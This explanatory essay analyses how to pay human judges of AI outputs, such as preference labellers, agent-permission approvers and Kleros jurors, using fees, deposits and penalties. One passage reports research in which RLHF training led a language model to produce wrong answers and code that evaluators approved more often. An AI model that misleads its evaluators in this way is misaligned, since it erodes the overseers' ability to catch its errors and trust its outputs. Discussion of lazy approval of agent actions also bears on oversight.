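# Paying people to judge AI outputs honestly and on time: fees, deposits and penalties

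## What changes when the thing judged is an AI output

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs, for example by picking the better of two chatbot answers or checking whether code does what it should. Users also judge when they approve or refuse an action before a software agent carries it out. Each of these people is a *judge*, whatever the job title (annotator, rater, juror, reviewer), and the party that wants the judgment and sets the pay is the *principal*. The principal sees the judge's answer but not how much thought went into it, and often cannot tell whether the answer is right because it has no correct answer to compare it with.

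Online courts and crowdsourcing platforms have three tools for the same difficulty. A *fee* is money for each case judged, which the platform may pay for any answer or only for some. A *deposit* is money or tokens that the judge puts up in advance and loses if the platform scores her answer as wrong or missing. A *penalty for silence* takes something, often part of the deposit, from a judge who accepted a case and missed the deadline. Kleros, the busiest blockchain-based online court, combines fees with deposits that outvoted jurors lose, according to *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review by Kleros staff and academics from two universities.

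### The work that judges do

The standard unit of paid judging is the *pairwise preference label*, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a mark for the response the judge prefers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have gathered millions of these labels. Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than grades. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two she likes better.

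*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses such labels to train a language model. The developer first fits a reward model, which scores responses so that the gap between two scores predicts how often judges prefer one response to the other. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, penalizing it for moving far from the starting model, where the scores become unreliable. Direct preference optimization is a shorter method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. Bad labels do damage with either method, and Liu and colleagues cite studies that found more than 20 percent noise in many preference datasets.

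Judging an AI output can take much more work than clicking a button. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian article that relays an investigation by 404 Media, describes contractors who rate ChatGPT. They read a prompt, summarize in a sentence what the user wanted, compare four answers, score each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and justify their choice in writing. One reported earning more than $50 an hour.

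Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for its user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, as the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Unlike a paid judge, the user earned no fee for answering, but her own code and machine were at stake. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on several subscription plans, a change it defends in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

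### Terms from economics

A *mechanism*, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz used the word, is a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. When people judge, the messages are their votes, and the outcome consists of the *verdict* (usually the majority's) and the payment to each judge.

An *equilibrium* is a set of messages in which each participant does as well as she can expect to, given what the others send. If a principal pays judges for agreeing with one another, it is an equilibrium for all of them to approve every output unread, because a lone judge who reads and dissents loses money. The same mechanism may have a better equilibrium in which everybody reads. The economist Eric Maskin gave the first general solution to the problem of designing a mechanism whose equilibria are all optimal in 1977, according to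 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007).

In the plain definition from Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory*, *incentive compatibility* means that each participant does best by reporting truthfully. In the Academy's example of a failure, Erika is selling a piano to Peter. Each names a price, and if his is higher than hers they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by naming more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter by naming less than it is worth to him, so some sales that would have benefited both fall through. Erika already knows what the piano is worth to her, but a judge has to work before she has anything to report. A payment rule for judges is therefore incentive compatible only if judging both carefully and honestly is each judge's best choice, given what one assumes about the others.

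The *participation condition* requires that a careful judge do at least as well by taking the job as by declining it. If reading a case properly takes $4 worth of her time and effort and earns her $3 on average, she will decline, even if the rule rewards care more than carelessness. This condition can also conflict with incentive compatibility. For the piano example, economists have proved that no voluntary, incentive-compatible mechanism produces a sale exactly when one would benefit both sides.

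*Moral hazard* is the carelessness that sets in when somebody else bears the consequences and cannot observe the conduct, as when a fully insured driver takes less care of the car. It requires a conflict of interests and an imperfect measure of conduct, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016). Preference labelling has both, since the judge has to make the effort and the company cannot see the quality. Contract theory's general advice is to tie pay to every outcome that carries information about effort. But pay should depend less on results when effort is harder to infer from them, which matters a great deal for judging. Strong rewards also draw effort towards whatever the payer can measure, so teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend too little time on creativity.

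*Ground truth* is a correct answer that somebody can check. For example, there is a ground truth about whether a program sorts a list correctly, but not about which of two condolence letters is kinder.

A *focal point* is an answer on which people converge without talking, because it stands out. Thomas Schelling's students, asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, tended to choose the clock at Grand Central at noon. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an experiment in which people were asked to name a year or an English city. Many gave their year of birth or their home town. When the experimenters paid them for matching an anonymous partner, most gave London and 1990, which was then the current year. A judge who is paid for matching other judges has the same reason to set her own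 view aside whenever she expects the others to answer differently.

### Honest, careful and correct reports

A report is *honest* if the judge gives the answer she believes, *careful* if she did the work the case requires before forming that belief, and *correct* if it agrees with the ground truth. A judge who skims an output, thinks it looks fine and approves it is honest but careless. If most outputs are fine, she will usually be correct too. A judge who studies a proof for an hour but misses a subtle gap is honest and careful but incorrect.

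People can also judge carefully without being honest. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which also relays reporting from 404 Media, quotes a contractor who had trained models for several firms and admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Unlike choosing at random, picking the worst output takes enough attention to identify it, so paying only for attention would not have prevented it. This is one anonymous confession, and it doesn't show how common the habit is.

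Models of judging differ in which of these failures they allow. Liu and colleagues assume that judges err from fatigue, lack of expertise or the wish to save effort, not from ill will. In their model, a judge either considers a case carefully or flips a coin. When she is careful, she picks the first response with probability *p*, the share of the population that prefers it. If she is careful on a fraction *q* of such cases, she picks the first response with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)/2. With *p* at 0.7, that is 70 percent for a judge who is always careful, 60 percent for one who is careful half the time and 50 percent for one who always flips a coin. The model doesn't cover the contractor who looks for the worst output. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat effort and truthfulness as separate parts of a judge's strategy. They define three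 incentive-compatibility properties and propose a payment scheme that they hope to prove satisfies all three.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is about getting AI systems to report what they believe, links honesty to correctness. Its argument also applies to people, as long as money motivates them. A principal cannot inspect a judge's beliefs, so it cannot pay for honesty directly. Where it knows the true answer, it can pay judges for giving it. A judge then earns most by giving the answer she thinks is most likely to be true, so she is honest even when she is wrong.

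Random errors in the principal's answer key need not remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose a judge is 70 percent sure that an output is sound, and the key is wrong at random in one case out of ten. She matches the key with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 if she reports "sound" and 0.34 if she reports "unsound", so she still earns more by reporting honestly. But if the key errs predictably, for example by favouring long answers, a judge who has learnt this will earn more by favouring long answers herself.

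When whoever hires the judges has no answer key, designers often use the consensus instead. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for having people audit AI services, defines an incorrect vote as one that disagrees with the consensus. An auditor who casts such a vote risks losing part of her stake, even if she disagreed because she alone noticed a real error.

### How an AI output differs from a dispute

*Decentralized justice* gives a typical example of a case before an online court. Alice hires Bob to make a promotional video, finds the result poor and says he ignored her specifications. Bob insists that he followed them. The case exists because Alice objected. Legal scholars have long studied how disputes are filtered in this way before trial. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* identifies Priest and Klein's lasting insight as the idea that some cases are more likely to settle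 than others, so litigated cases are not a random sample of all disputes. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of trials under certain conditions, has not held up. The filter therefore doesn't necessarily leave jurors with evenly balanced cases, but it does remove many that nobody thought worth disputing.

AI outputs usually reach the judge without such a filter, and most of them may be acceptable. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. It attributes this partly to most commands being routine and partly to users clicking by reflex, an interpretation that helps it promote an automated replacement for these approvals. The approval rate also depends heavily on what people are judging, since the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Where errors are rare, a judge must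 read many good outputs to find one bad one, so each error found takes a lot of attention.

Alice and Bob also do part of the court's work, since each has a reason to gather evidence and contest a bad ruling. They have money in escrow, and the winner pays the jurors a small fee from it. When jurors judge a chatbot answer in a labelling queue, the principal pays them and nobody argues against the answer. A person whom a wrong answer might later harm doesn't know that anyone judged it.

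A judge of AI outputs can ask another AI model to do the judging. A juror in Alice's case could try that too, but it is easier with AI outputs because a prompt with two written answers is already in the form a chatbot takes as input. The second model may also share the first one's blind spots. The practice is common enough that firms dismiss people for it. Mercor, which supplies reviewers for ChatGPT-related material, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit it and that it removes offenders at once, according to International Business Times. Guidelines for the contractors' auditors forbid AI-detection tools on the grounds that they are unreliable.

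Two careful people judging AI outputs can also disagree without either being wrong. Courts face questions of taste too, such as what counts as "reasonable" wear and tear in a rented flat, but a court has to settle on one ruling. Liu and colleagues point out that preference labels typically have no true answer, because people may legitimately prefer different things. In their model, when 70 percent of people prefer the first response, two careful judges agree only 58 percent of the time, and a careful judge agrees with a coin-flipper 50 percent of the time. In that case, a payment rule that treats agreement as a sign of care has a gap of only eight percentage points to work with. It is also not obvious that the developer should want the majority's taste. Rawat stresses that pooling labels from many people does not recover a neutral human preference, and that the result depends on whom the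 developer hired and how it combined their answers.

AI outputs also require many more judgments. Kleros had completed a little over 1,500 disputes by 2023. By contrast, some OpenAI-related projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to a document that 404 Media reviewed, and a developer using Claude Code could face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. Evaluators have little time per case, and the principal sometimes reduces it further. In Bianet's article *Humans in the machine*, an evaluator on a project for a leading AI laboratory said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she lost the pay for tasks that ran over.

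Finally, a ruling on Bob's video moves one sum of money once, while a verdict on an AI output may allow an irreversible action or become training data that shapes a model's later answers to everyone. The principal cannot wait for the training results and then work out whom to pay, because the trained model's performance is only what Liu and colleagues call an aggregate, delayed and noisy proxy for a judge's effort. Judges can also be motivated by the chance to influence a future system. Rawat lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated people among those who supply labels, and the latter two may care more about what the model learns than about the fee.

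## Fees for each case judged

Suppose a company pays a judge 60 cents for every chatbot answer she rates. Reading an answer properly takes her six minutes and skimming it takes one, so she makes $6 an hour by reading and $36 an hour by skimming. Doubling the fee doubles both figures and widens the gap from $30 an hour to $60. She may be more willing to take the job at the higher fee, but the fee gives her no reason to read the answers properly.

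This kind of fee is *flat* because the company pays it for any answer. A payment rule meets the *effort condition* if the judge is better off judging carefully than carelessly, even after accounting for the effort. A flat fee of any size fails this condition on its own, since she earns the same amount for the case either way and only careful work takes effort. If more cases are always waiting, a flat fee also rewards volume, because judging carelessly leaves her time to collect more fees.

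### Flat fees in practice

In a classic 2009 study by Mason and Watts, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, received a fixed amount per task and could do as many tasks as they liked. According to *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013), workers on higher pay did more tasks but did them no better. Higher pay also raised what workers thought the task was worth, and they consistently said a fair price would be higher than what they had received.

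In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared three ways of paying workers while keeping hourly earnings roughly level. They asked 356 Mechanical Turk workers to look for planets in graphs of the brightness of distant stars, which dips when a planet passes in front. One group earned 3.3 cents per graph, another 8 cents per minute, and a third 2 cents for every dip they marked. Nobody's pay depended on accuracy, which the researchers measured using artificial dips they had added to a quarter of the graphs.

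Each group did more of whatever it was paid for. Workers paid per graph spent 21 seconds on each graph, found 45 percent of the dips, and got 66 percent of their marks right. Workers paid per minute spent 35 seconds on each graph, found 50 percent of the dips, and got 71 percent of their marks right. Workers paid per mark made about 40 percent more marks per graph than the other groups, but were right least often. Paying by the minute cost about 4.6 cents per graph instead of 3.3, and those workers were idle 15 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in the other groups.

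Payment per item doesn't always do this much harm. Safelite, an American company that installs car windshields, became 44 percent more productive after it switched from hourly wages to payment per windshield. But Mao and colleagues note that Safelite also had a policy that discouraged shoddy work. It is also easier to notice a badly fitted windshield than a judgment made without reading the chatbot's answer.

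The planet hunters had no such check on their accuracy, but those paid per graph still didn't rush through at the five-second minimum the researchers had set. Many said they stopped because they doubted the quality of their work. On Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a task can reject the result. The worker then gets nothing, and her approval rating, which others use to screen applicants, goes down. So a fee that looks flat still depends partly on whether the work seems good enough.

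In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) measured how guaranteeing payment affects the quality of work. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 typos they had inserted, and told half of them that finding a single typo would guarantee payment. Among workers with no chance of a bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos on average than those without it.

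This may also explain an apparent conflict with Mason and Watts. When Ho and colleagues gave workers an extra dollar with no conditions attached, those without the guarantee found 1.3 more typos. In their model, a worker chooses the quality of her work, *q*, to maximize

*p* · Pr(base | *q*) + *b* · Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*),

where *p* is the basic fee, *b* is any bonus, *c*(*q*) is the cost of producing that quality, and the two probabilities are her own beliefs about whether she will be paid. If she thinks better work is less likely to be rejected, then raising *p* gives her a reason to work harder. If she thinks nobody checks, or already knows how little work is enough, the reason disappears.

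### Paying for correct answers

A principal that can check answers can pay judges only for the correct ones. Suppose a careful judge is right 90 percent of the time and a guesser 50 percent. A fee of *r* per correct answer then earns the careful judge 0.4*r* more per case on average. If being careful costs her 40 cents per case, *r* must be at least $1 to make care worthwhile. In general, the fee must be at least the cost of care divided by the accuracy that care adds.

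That calculation assumes a fixed number of cases. In the example at the start of this section, a careful judge assesses ten answers an hour and is right about nine of them, while a guesser assesses sixty and is right about thirty, so the guesser still earns more than three times as much. The principal can prevent this by limiting how many cases each judge takes, deducting money for wrong answers, or paying for a batch only if enough of it is right. If a judge must get at least fifteen cases right in a batch of twenty to be paid, a guesser will be paid about 2 percent of the time and a careful judge about 99 percent.

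Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, study what a principal should pay when it eventually learns the truth but can't charge the judge for mistakes. They prove that no contract does better than one that pays only for correct reports, though the fee may differ from one correct answer to another. In their model, effort either reveals the truth or reveals nothing, and a judge who learns nothing falls back on whichever answer pays best on average. She works to earn the fee for the answer she would otherwise miss, so a higher fee for the fallback answer doesn't motivate her, since she could give that answer without working.

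For example, suppose 20 percent of outputs are faulty, and careful reading costs the judge $1 and reveals the truth 80 percent of the time. A judge who would otherwise approve everything gains a correct rejection in 16 percent of cases by reading, so the fee for a correct rejection must be at least $1/0.16 = $6.25. This minimum is higher when faults are rarer. The principal must also pay about $1.56 for a correct approval, or the judge would do better by rejecting everything unread. With these two fees, the principal spends an average of $2.25 per case. A single fee for every correct answer would have to be $6.25, and the average cost would be $6 per case.

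Few principals learn the truth about every AI output, so in practice they would tie the bonus to a sample of test items with known answers. Ho and colleagues tested performance bonuses on crowd work that could be checked. In their proofreading experiment, they offered some workers $1 for finding at least 75 percent as many typos as other workers had found. These workers found 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus, a difference that was only just statistically significant. An unconditional $1 bonus produced the same gain but brought the cost to $1.50 per worker, compared with 97 cents for the conditional bonus. In a second task, judging whether pairs of images were identical, workers did better with a $1 bonus for getting 80 percent right than with an unconditional payment of the same total size.

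The bonus has to be large enough for workers to notice. In the proofreading task, adding a 5-cent bonus to the 50-cent fee had little or no effect, while each additional dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found. The score required for the bonus mattered less, although requiring workers to find every typo that others had found brought no clear gain, perhaps because some gave up.

Yin and colleagues found that workers did no better with a bonus of 32 cents than with one of 4 cents, whether they were clicking buttons or spotting differences between pictures. But every group was offered a bonus, and even 4 cents was four times the basic fee, so Ho and colleagues suggest that workers may already have been trying their hardest for the smallest bonus. Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. Workers did two tasks in a row, each with five differences to find. From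 the first task to the second, performance fell by 0.62 differences more among workers whose bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4 than among workers who had 4 cents throughout. A company that cuts a bonus may therefore get worse work than if it had offered the lower one from the start.

When the correct answer isn't known, a judge's pay can depend on other judges' answers instead. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, found that Mechanical Turk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their fellow workers' answers. Such rules give judges other reasons to misreport, which are discussed under peer scoring.

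### Paying for independent work

A judge often has an AI answer in front of her and must decide whether to accept it or work the case out herself. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that she may accept too often even if she is perfectly rational and knows how reliable both she and the AI are. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right, and P_H the probability that she would be right after working on the case. She gains γ if the final answer is correct and loses β if it is wrong, and working costs her λ. Her expected payoffs are

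accept: P_AI · γ − (1 − P_AI) · β

solve: P_H · γ − (1 − P_H) · β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

The last term is the bias. If a judge earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and working on a case costs her the equivalent of 1 penny, the bias is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. A judge who would be right 85 percent of the time then accepts the AI's answer whenever it has at least a 68 percent chance of being right. This is a rational form of *lazy approval* (accepting an AI output without examining it). Higher stakes reduce the bias, but it disappears only if the work costs her nothing.

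The proposed remedy is a bonus θ for solving a case oneself and getting it right. It adds θ · P_H to the expected payoff from solving, so the condition for accepting becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ · P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

The bias disappears when θ = λ/P_H. For the judge in the example, that is 1 penny divided by 0.85, or about 1.2 pence. A larger bonus biases her the other way. If she earned 3 pence for any correct answer and a further 3 pence for solving it herself, the right-hand side would be about 1.37, so she would never accept the AI's answer, however reliable it was. To set the right bonus, the principal has to estimate λ and P_H, which Holstein and colleagues acknowledge are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks.

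The experiment divided 180 people in the United States into three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and confidence level, then either accepted the label or solved the case themselves. The first group earned the same for a correct label either way. The second group earned a fixed bonus for each case they solved correctly themselves. The third earned a targeted bonus for doing so only when the AI's confidence was low. Performance pay was capped at £1.80 per person in each group.

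| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accepting a correct AI label | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for solving a case correctly | 6p | 6p | 9p if AI confidence was low, otherwise 3p |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Share of AI labels accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point and reduced the number of photographs finished by about 7 percent. Multiplying accuracy by the number finished gives roughly 16.3 correct labels per person with no bonus, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus would therefore have been the worst choice for a principal that wants as many correct labels as possible in five minutes. It could still be worth using where each error does a lot of harm.

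The one-point gain in accuracy is less certain than the reported significance of the differences between groups (p < 0.001) suggests. The gain is only 0.09 times the typical spread between participants. With 60 people per group, a difference that small would normally give a t statistic of about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance, but Holstein and colleagues report 5.04. The discrepancy may arise because their analysis gave more weight to participants with more precise scores. The fall in the share of AI labels accepted is far too large to be due to chance.

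The case for the targeted bonus is stronger on the ten photographs chosen because people were better at them than the AI. On those, accuracy was 57.3 percent with the targeted bonus and 49.9 percent without any bonus. The researchers also argue that the bonus directed effort to the right photographs, because accuracy rose significantly only on photographs that carried a bonus. But the gain was 1.3 points on those photographs and 1.0 point on the rest, so the contrast is weak.

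The fixed bonus shows how hard it is to pay people to judge independently. Some participants said they chose to solve cases where they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. People chose "solve" and then entered the AI's label at a rate of 45 percent with the fixed bonus, 32 percent with the targeted one and 17 percent with none. Some of them had surely looked at the photograph and reached the same conclusion, but the payment rule provided no way to distinguish them from those who had copied.

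Sorting photographs with an AI's advice is fairly similar to approving or rejecting AI outputs, but bonuses are easier to use for sorting because each photograph had a known label and anyone could attempt the task without training. Judging chatbot answers may require expertise, and there may be no correct answer on which to base a bonus.

### What pay cannot buy

The minimum fee per correct answer that is enough to motivate careful judging is the cost of taking care divided by the accuracy that care adds. If care adds very little accuracy, the fee has to be very large, and if care adds none, no fee will work.

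Ho and colleagues found two tasks of this kind. In one, 220 workers copied out handwritten text, and a $1 bonus for transcribing 90 percent of the words correctly made no significant difference. Workers without the bonus already got 95 percent right, so they had little room to improve. In the other, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got only 75 percent of the words right, but none of three versions of the bonus helped. The researchers suggest that workers had reached the limit of their ability.

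In the tasks where bonuses helped, people who spent longer also did better. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in comparing images. There was no significant relationship for the handwriting and speech tasks. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial with a flat fee before offering a bonus, to see whether slower workers produce better work. This is a cheap test for a company that hires judges of AI outputs, provided it has correct answers for the trial. However, the pattern is only a correlation across four tasks. Slower workers may also be more skilled or conscientious, in which case paying others to slow down would improve their work less than the trial suggests.

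AI outputs pose a difficulty that accented speech doesn't, because developers train models to produce outputs that people approve of. In 2024, Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a language model's answers to reading questions, and the programs it had written, were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but the evaluators approved its wrong outputs more often. A bonus for correct judgments would give evaluators a reason to look harder, but it wouldn't teach them to recognize a persuasive mistake. If an output is misleading enough, a few minutes of honest reading may add little accuracy, and then even a large bonus would mostly reward luck.

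### Pay on commercial rating platforms

The main advantage of hourly pay is that judges lose nothing by reading slowly, but commercial platforms often weaken it by setting a time limit for each task. Suppose a judge earns $30 an hour but, like the evaluator in Bianet's article, loses the pay for tasks that run over the limit. If the limit is 20 minutes and a case needs 25, she earns $10 for submitting a half-checked answer on time and nothing for finishing the job.

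Platforms can also remove people, as Mercor says it does when reviewers use AI, and for a well-paid judge that threat can matter more than any bonus. A judge who earns $50 an hour on a platform, could earn $20 elsewhere and expects another 500 hours of work would lose $15,000 if she were removed. If skimming a case saves her $10 worth of effort, she will read it properly when skimming adds more than one chance in 1,500 to her risk of removal. High pay can produce careful work even when the fee for each case is flat, much as the unconditional dollar did for the proofreaders who worried about rejection.

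The threat of removal only encourages care if careless judges are more likely to be removed than careful ones. A platform whose auditors may not use AI-detection software could struggle to identify a judge who copies a chatbot's verdict, especially if the verdict is usually right. And if auditors treat disagreement with their own view as a sign of carelessness, a judge is safest guessing what they will think. The threat also weakens as the work runs out. With ten hours left on the project, removal would cost the same judge only $300, and she would read the case only if skimming added at least a 1-in-30 chance of removal.

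## Deposits that judges lose when they are outvoted

A judge who puts up a deposit before seeing each case has as much to lose on her last case as on her first, whereas the threat of removal weakens as the work runs out. Kleros has run courts that use such deposits since 2018. Its jurors decide disputes between people and questions such as whether an item belongs on a list, so its record is only indirect evidence about judging AI outputs.

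### A Kleros case from start to finish

Suppose Alice takes her complaint about Bob's video to Kleros. People who want to serve as jurors have already *staked* tokens called PNK, meaning they have locked them in an account that Kleros's software controls. They stake in a court for a particular kind of case, such as translation or software. *Kleros* (Lesaege, Ast and George, 2019) explains that the software draws tokens at random and the owner of each drawn token becomes a juror. Someone who owns 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens staked in a court has a 20 percent chance at each draw, and if the software draws her tokens twice, she gets two votes. Because the software draws tokens rather than people, nobody can improve her chances by opening many accounts.

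Alice and Bob submit their evidence, and the jurors, often three at first, read it and vote. In some courts, everyone can see each vote as it comes in. In others, jurors submit scrambled votes that nobody can read, then reveal them once all the votes are in. The option with the most votes wins, and the software transfers the disputed money accordingly. A dissatisfied party can pay for an appeal to a panel with twice as many jurors plus one.

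Kleros calls a juror *coherent* if she voted for the option that finally won. Coherent jurors share the whole panel's fees. The others get no fee and lose part of their stake to the coherent jurors. After an appeal, the last panel's ruling determines who was coherent in every earlier round. A juror who expects an appeal therefore has a reason to vote for what the larger panel will decide, even if the rest of her own panel disagrees.

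The amounts can be small. *KIP-87*, a 2026 proposal for a court that decides what belongs on curated lists, set the fee at 7.2 xDAI per juror, with each xDAI meant to be worth one dollar. Jurors would stake at least 1,400 PNK and lose 672 PNK, or 48 percent of that minimum, for each losing vote. If a panel of three split two to one, each juror in the majority would receive $10.80 and 336 PNK. The panel would cost about $22 in fees, and the periods for evidence, voting, revealing votes and appealing would take nearly nine days in total. Kleros's token holders approved the court, but Kleros reported in May 2026 that an error in the queued transaction had blocked its creation.

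### When care pays

Suppose a judge gains *b* if she matches the verdict and loses *d* if she doesn't. She matches with probability *q* if she is careful and *r* if she is careless, and being careful costs her *c*. Her expected payoffs are

careful: *qb* − (1 − *q*)*d* − *c*

careless: *rb* − (1 − *r*)*d*

Subtracting one from the other gives the effort condition:

(*q* − *r*)(*b* + *d*) ≥ *c*.

For example, suppose a juror values the effort of reading the evidence in Alice's case at $5. She will match the verdict 85 percent of the time if she reads it and 50 percent if she flips a coin. Then *b* + *d* must be at least $5/0.35 = $14.29 to make reading worthwhile. Only the sum matters for effort, so a $14.29 bonus with no deposit is as effective as a $7.15 bonus with a $7.15 deposit.

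The split between the two does matter for the participation condition, which is

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*d* ≥ *c*.

With a gain and a deposit of $7.15 each, a careful juror receives $5 on average, which just covers her effort. A gain of $4 and a deposit of $11 would also satisfy the effort condition, but she would lose $3.25 per case and stay away. *KIP-85*, a draft proposal to have reviewers check every Kleros verdict, sets *b* at zero, so reviewers could lose their stake but never gain. One commenter asked why he would take part if he could only lose money and time. The proposer answered that the same people would also serve as ordinary jurors and earn more in that role, so the jury fees would have to cover both jobs.

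George, in *Parameterization for Kleros courts*, adds a requirement that careless jurors lose money on average, so that nobody can profit from a program that votes without looking at the case. If careless jurors flip a coin, the deposit must be larger than the gain. But they can often do better than a coin. In a court that mostly decided whether to admit tokens to a list, someone who always voted to reject would have matched about 70 percent of the rulings. The actual jurors' votes matched the ruling 89 percent of the time.

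The cheapest combination that covers a careful judge's effort and leaves a careless one with nothing is

*b* = *c*(1 − *r*)/(*q* − *r*) and *d* = *cr*/(*q* − *r*).

With *c* at $5, *q* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.7, the gain is $7.50 and the deposit is $17.50. If one answer won 95 percent of the time, the deposit would have to be 19 times the gain, which is a serious obstacle where AI outputs are rarely wrong.

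Jurors who can ask a chatbot cause the same difficulty. If the chatbot's answer matches the verdict 85 percent of the time and careful reading does so 90 percent of the time, the gain must be $15 and the deposit $85. George is not sure that Kleros should try to stop jurors from using AI that takes the evidence into account, because it might reach sensible rulings. That argument is weaker when the case is an AI output, because the chatbot and the model being judged may share blind spots.

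Small panels weaken the incentive too. The 50 percent figure for a coin-flipper assumes that her own vote doesn't affect the verdict, but on a panel of three it often does. If each of the other two jurors votes correctly 85 percent of the time, they split in about a quarter of cases, and then she is in the majority whichever way she votes. She ends up in the majority 63 percent of the time by flipping a coin and 87 percent by reading carefully, so unless someone appeals, *b* + *d* must be at least $20.41 instead of $14.29.

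### When careful judges disagree

In a contested case, the evidence may be so mixed that a careful juror matches the verdict only 70 percent of the time. If she gains $7.15 when she matches and loses $7.15 when she doesn't, she receives $2.86 on average for $5 worth of effort, while a juror who flips a coin breaks even. Only the careful juror, then, has a reason to leave. If enough careful jurors leave, the verdict will depend on people who didn't read the evidence, and those who still read it will match even less often.

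The principal can prevent this by raising the stakes. The gain and the deposit must each be $12.50 if careful jurors match 70 percent of the time, and $25 if they match 60 percent. But the principal has to set them before it knows which cases will be contested, and the odds of matching can vary within one court. Kleros reports that in the court that kept the token list, jurors were coherent in 92 percent of first-round votes but only 78 percent of second-round votes, which jurors cast after somebody had appealed. With a gain of $7.50 and a deposit of $17.50, a careful juror who matched 78 percent of the time would lose about $3 per case.

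Preference labels are even less suited to this kind of deposit. If 70 percent of people prefer one chatbot answer to another, a judge who honestly reports her own preference will match a large panel's verdict only 70 percent of the time, however carefully she reads, while someone who can predict the popular choice will match it almost every time. Judges in the other 30 percent lose money for answering honestly, which encourages them to hide their preference, even though the developer may be collecting labels to find out how many people share it.

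### What a deposit adds to a bonus

A principal could pay a larger bonus instead of requiring deposits. In the dispute example, a $14.29 bonus would cost the principal about $12.15 for each careful juror, compared with $5 when the gain and the deposit are both $7.15. A deposit scheme is equivalent to charging jurors *d* to enter and paying a bonus of *b* + *d*, so the entry charge covers part of the bonus.

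The charge also affects who applies. With the $14.29 bonus, a judge who flips a coin earns $7.15 per case and has a reason to stay. With the deposit she earns nothing, and a judge who reads the evidence but matches only 60 percent of the time loses $3.57 per case. Nethermind's *Mechanism for curation of jurors* presents the argument that people who join a court without the right skills will lose money and tend to leave, but raises the question of whether this is enough for cases that need technical expertise. This mechanism selects for judges who agree with the majority, and they are not necessarily experts.

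People tend to mind losing a dollar more than they enjoy gaining one, so a deposit may motivate them more than an equal bonus. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Hossain and List (2012), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, found that teams in a Chinese factory produced about 1 percent more when managers presented a bonus as something they could lose rather than gain. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, found little difference between the two presentations when they paid online workers to press keys. In both experiments, workers risked losing a provisional bonus, which may feel different from losing their own money.

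The same dislike of losses makes people less willing to put up a deposit. A careful juror who counts each lost dollar as two will refuse the $7.15 terms, because to her they are worth $1.07 less per case than her effort. Cutting only the deposit would let a program profit by flipping coins in thousands of cases, since loss aversion would not deter it. The principal has to raise both the payment and the deposit to about $9.10. As George notes, there may be no workable terms if jurors dislike losses enough. In this example, no terms work if a lost dollar counts for more than about 5.7 gained ones.

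Deposits also exclude people who have no money to spare. Kleros jurors lock up tokens whether or not the software picks them for a case, and those who stake more get more cases. Kleros now pays people to stake. According to *KIP-66*, which set up the payments, Kleros distributed 61.7 million PNK to staking jurors between January 2024 and October 2025, or about 8 percent of the total supply. The proportion of tokens staked reached 36 percent, up from 16 percent in 2021. A company that demanded deposits from people who rate chatbot answers would have to make similar payments, or it would get labels only from people who could afford the deposit.

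### When the majority is wrong

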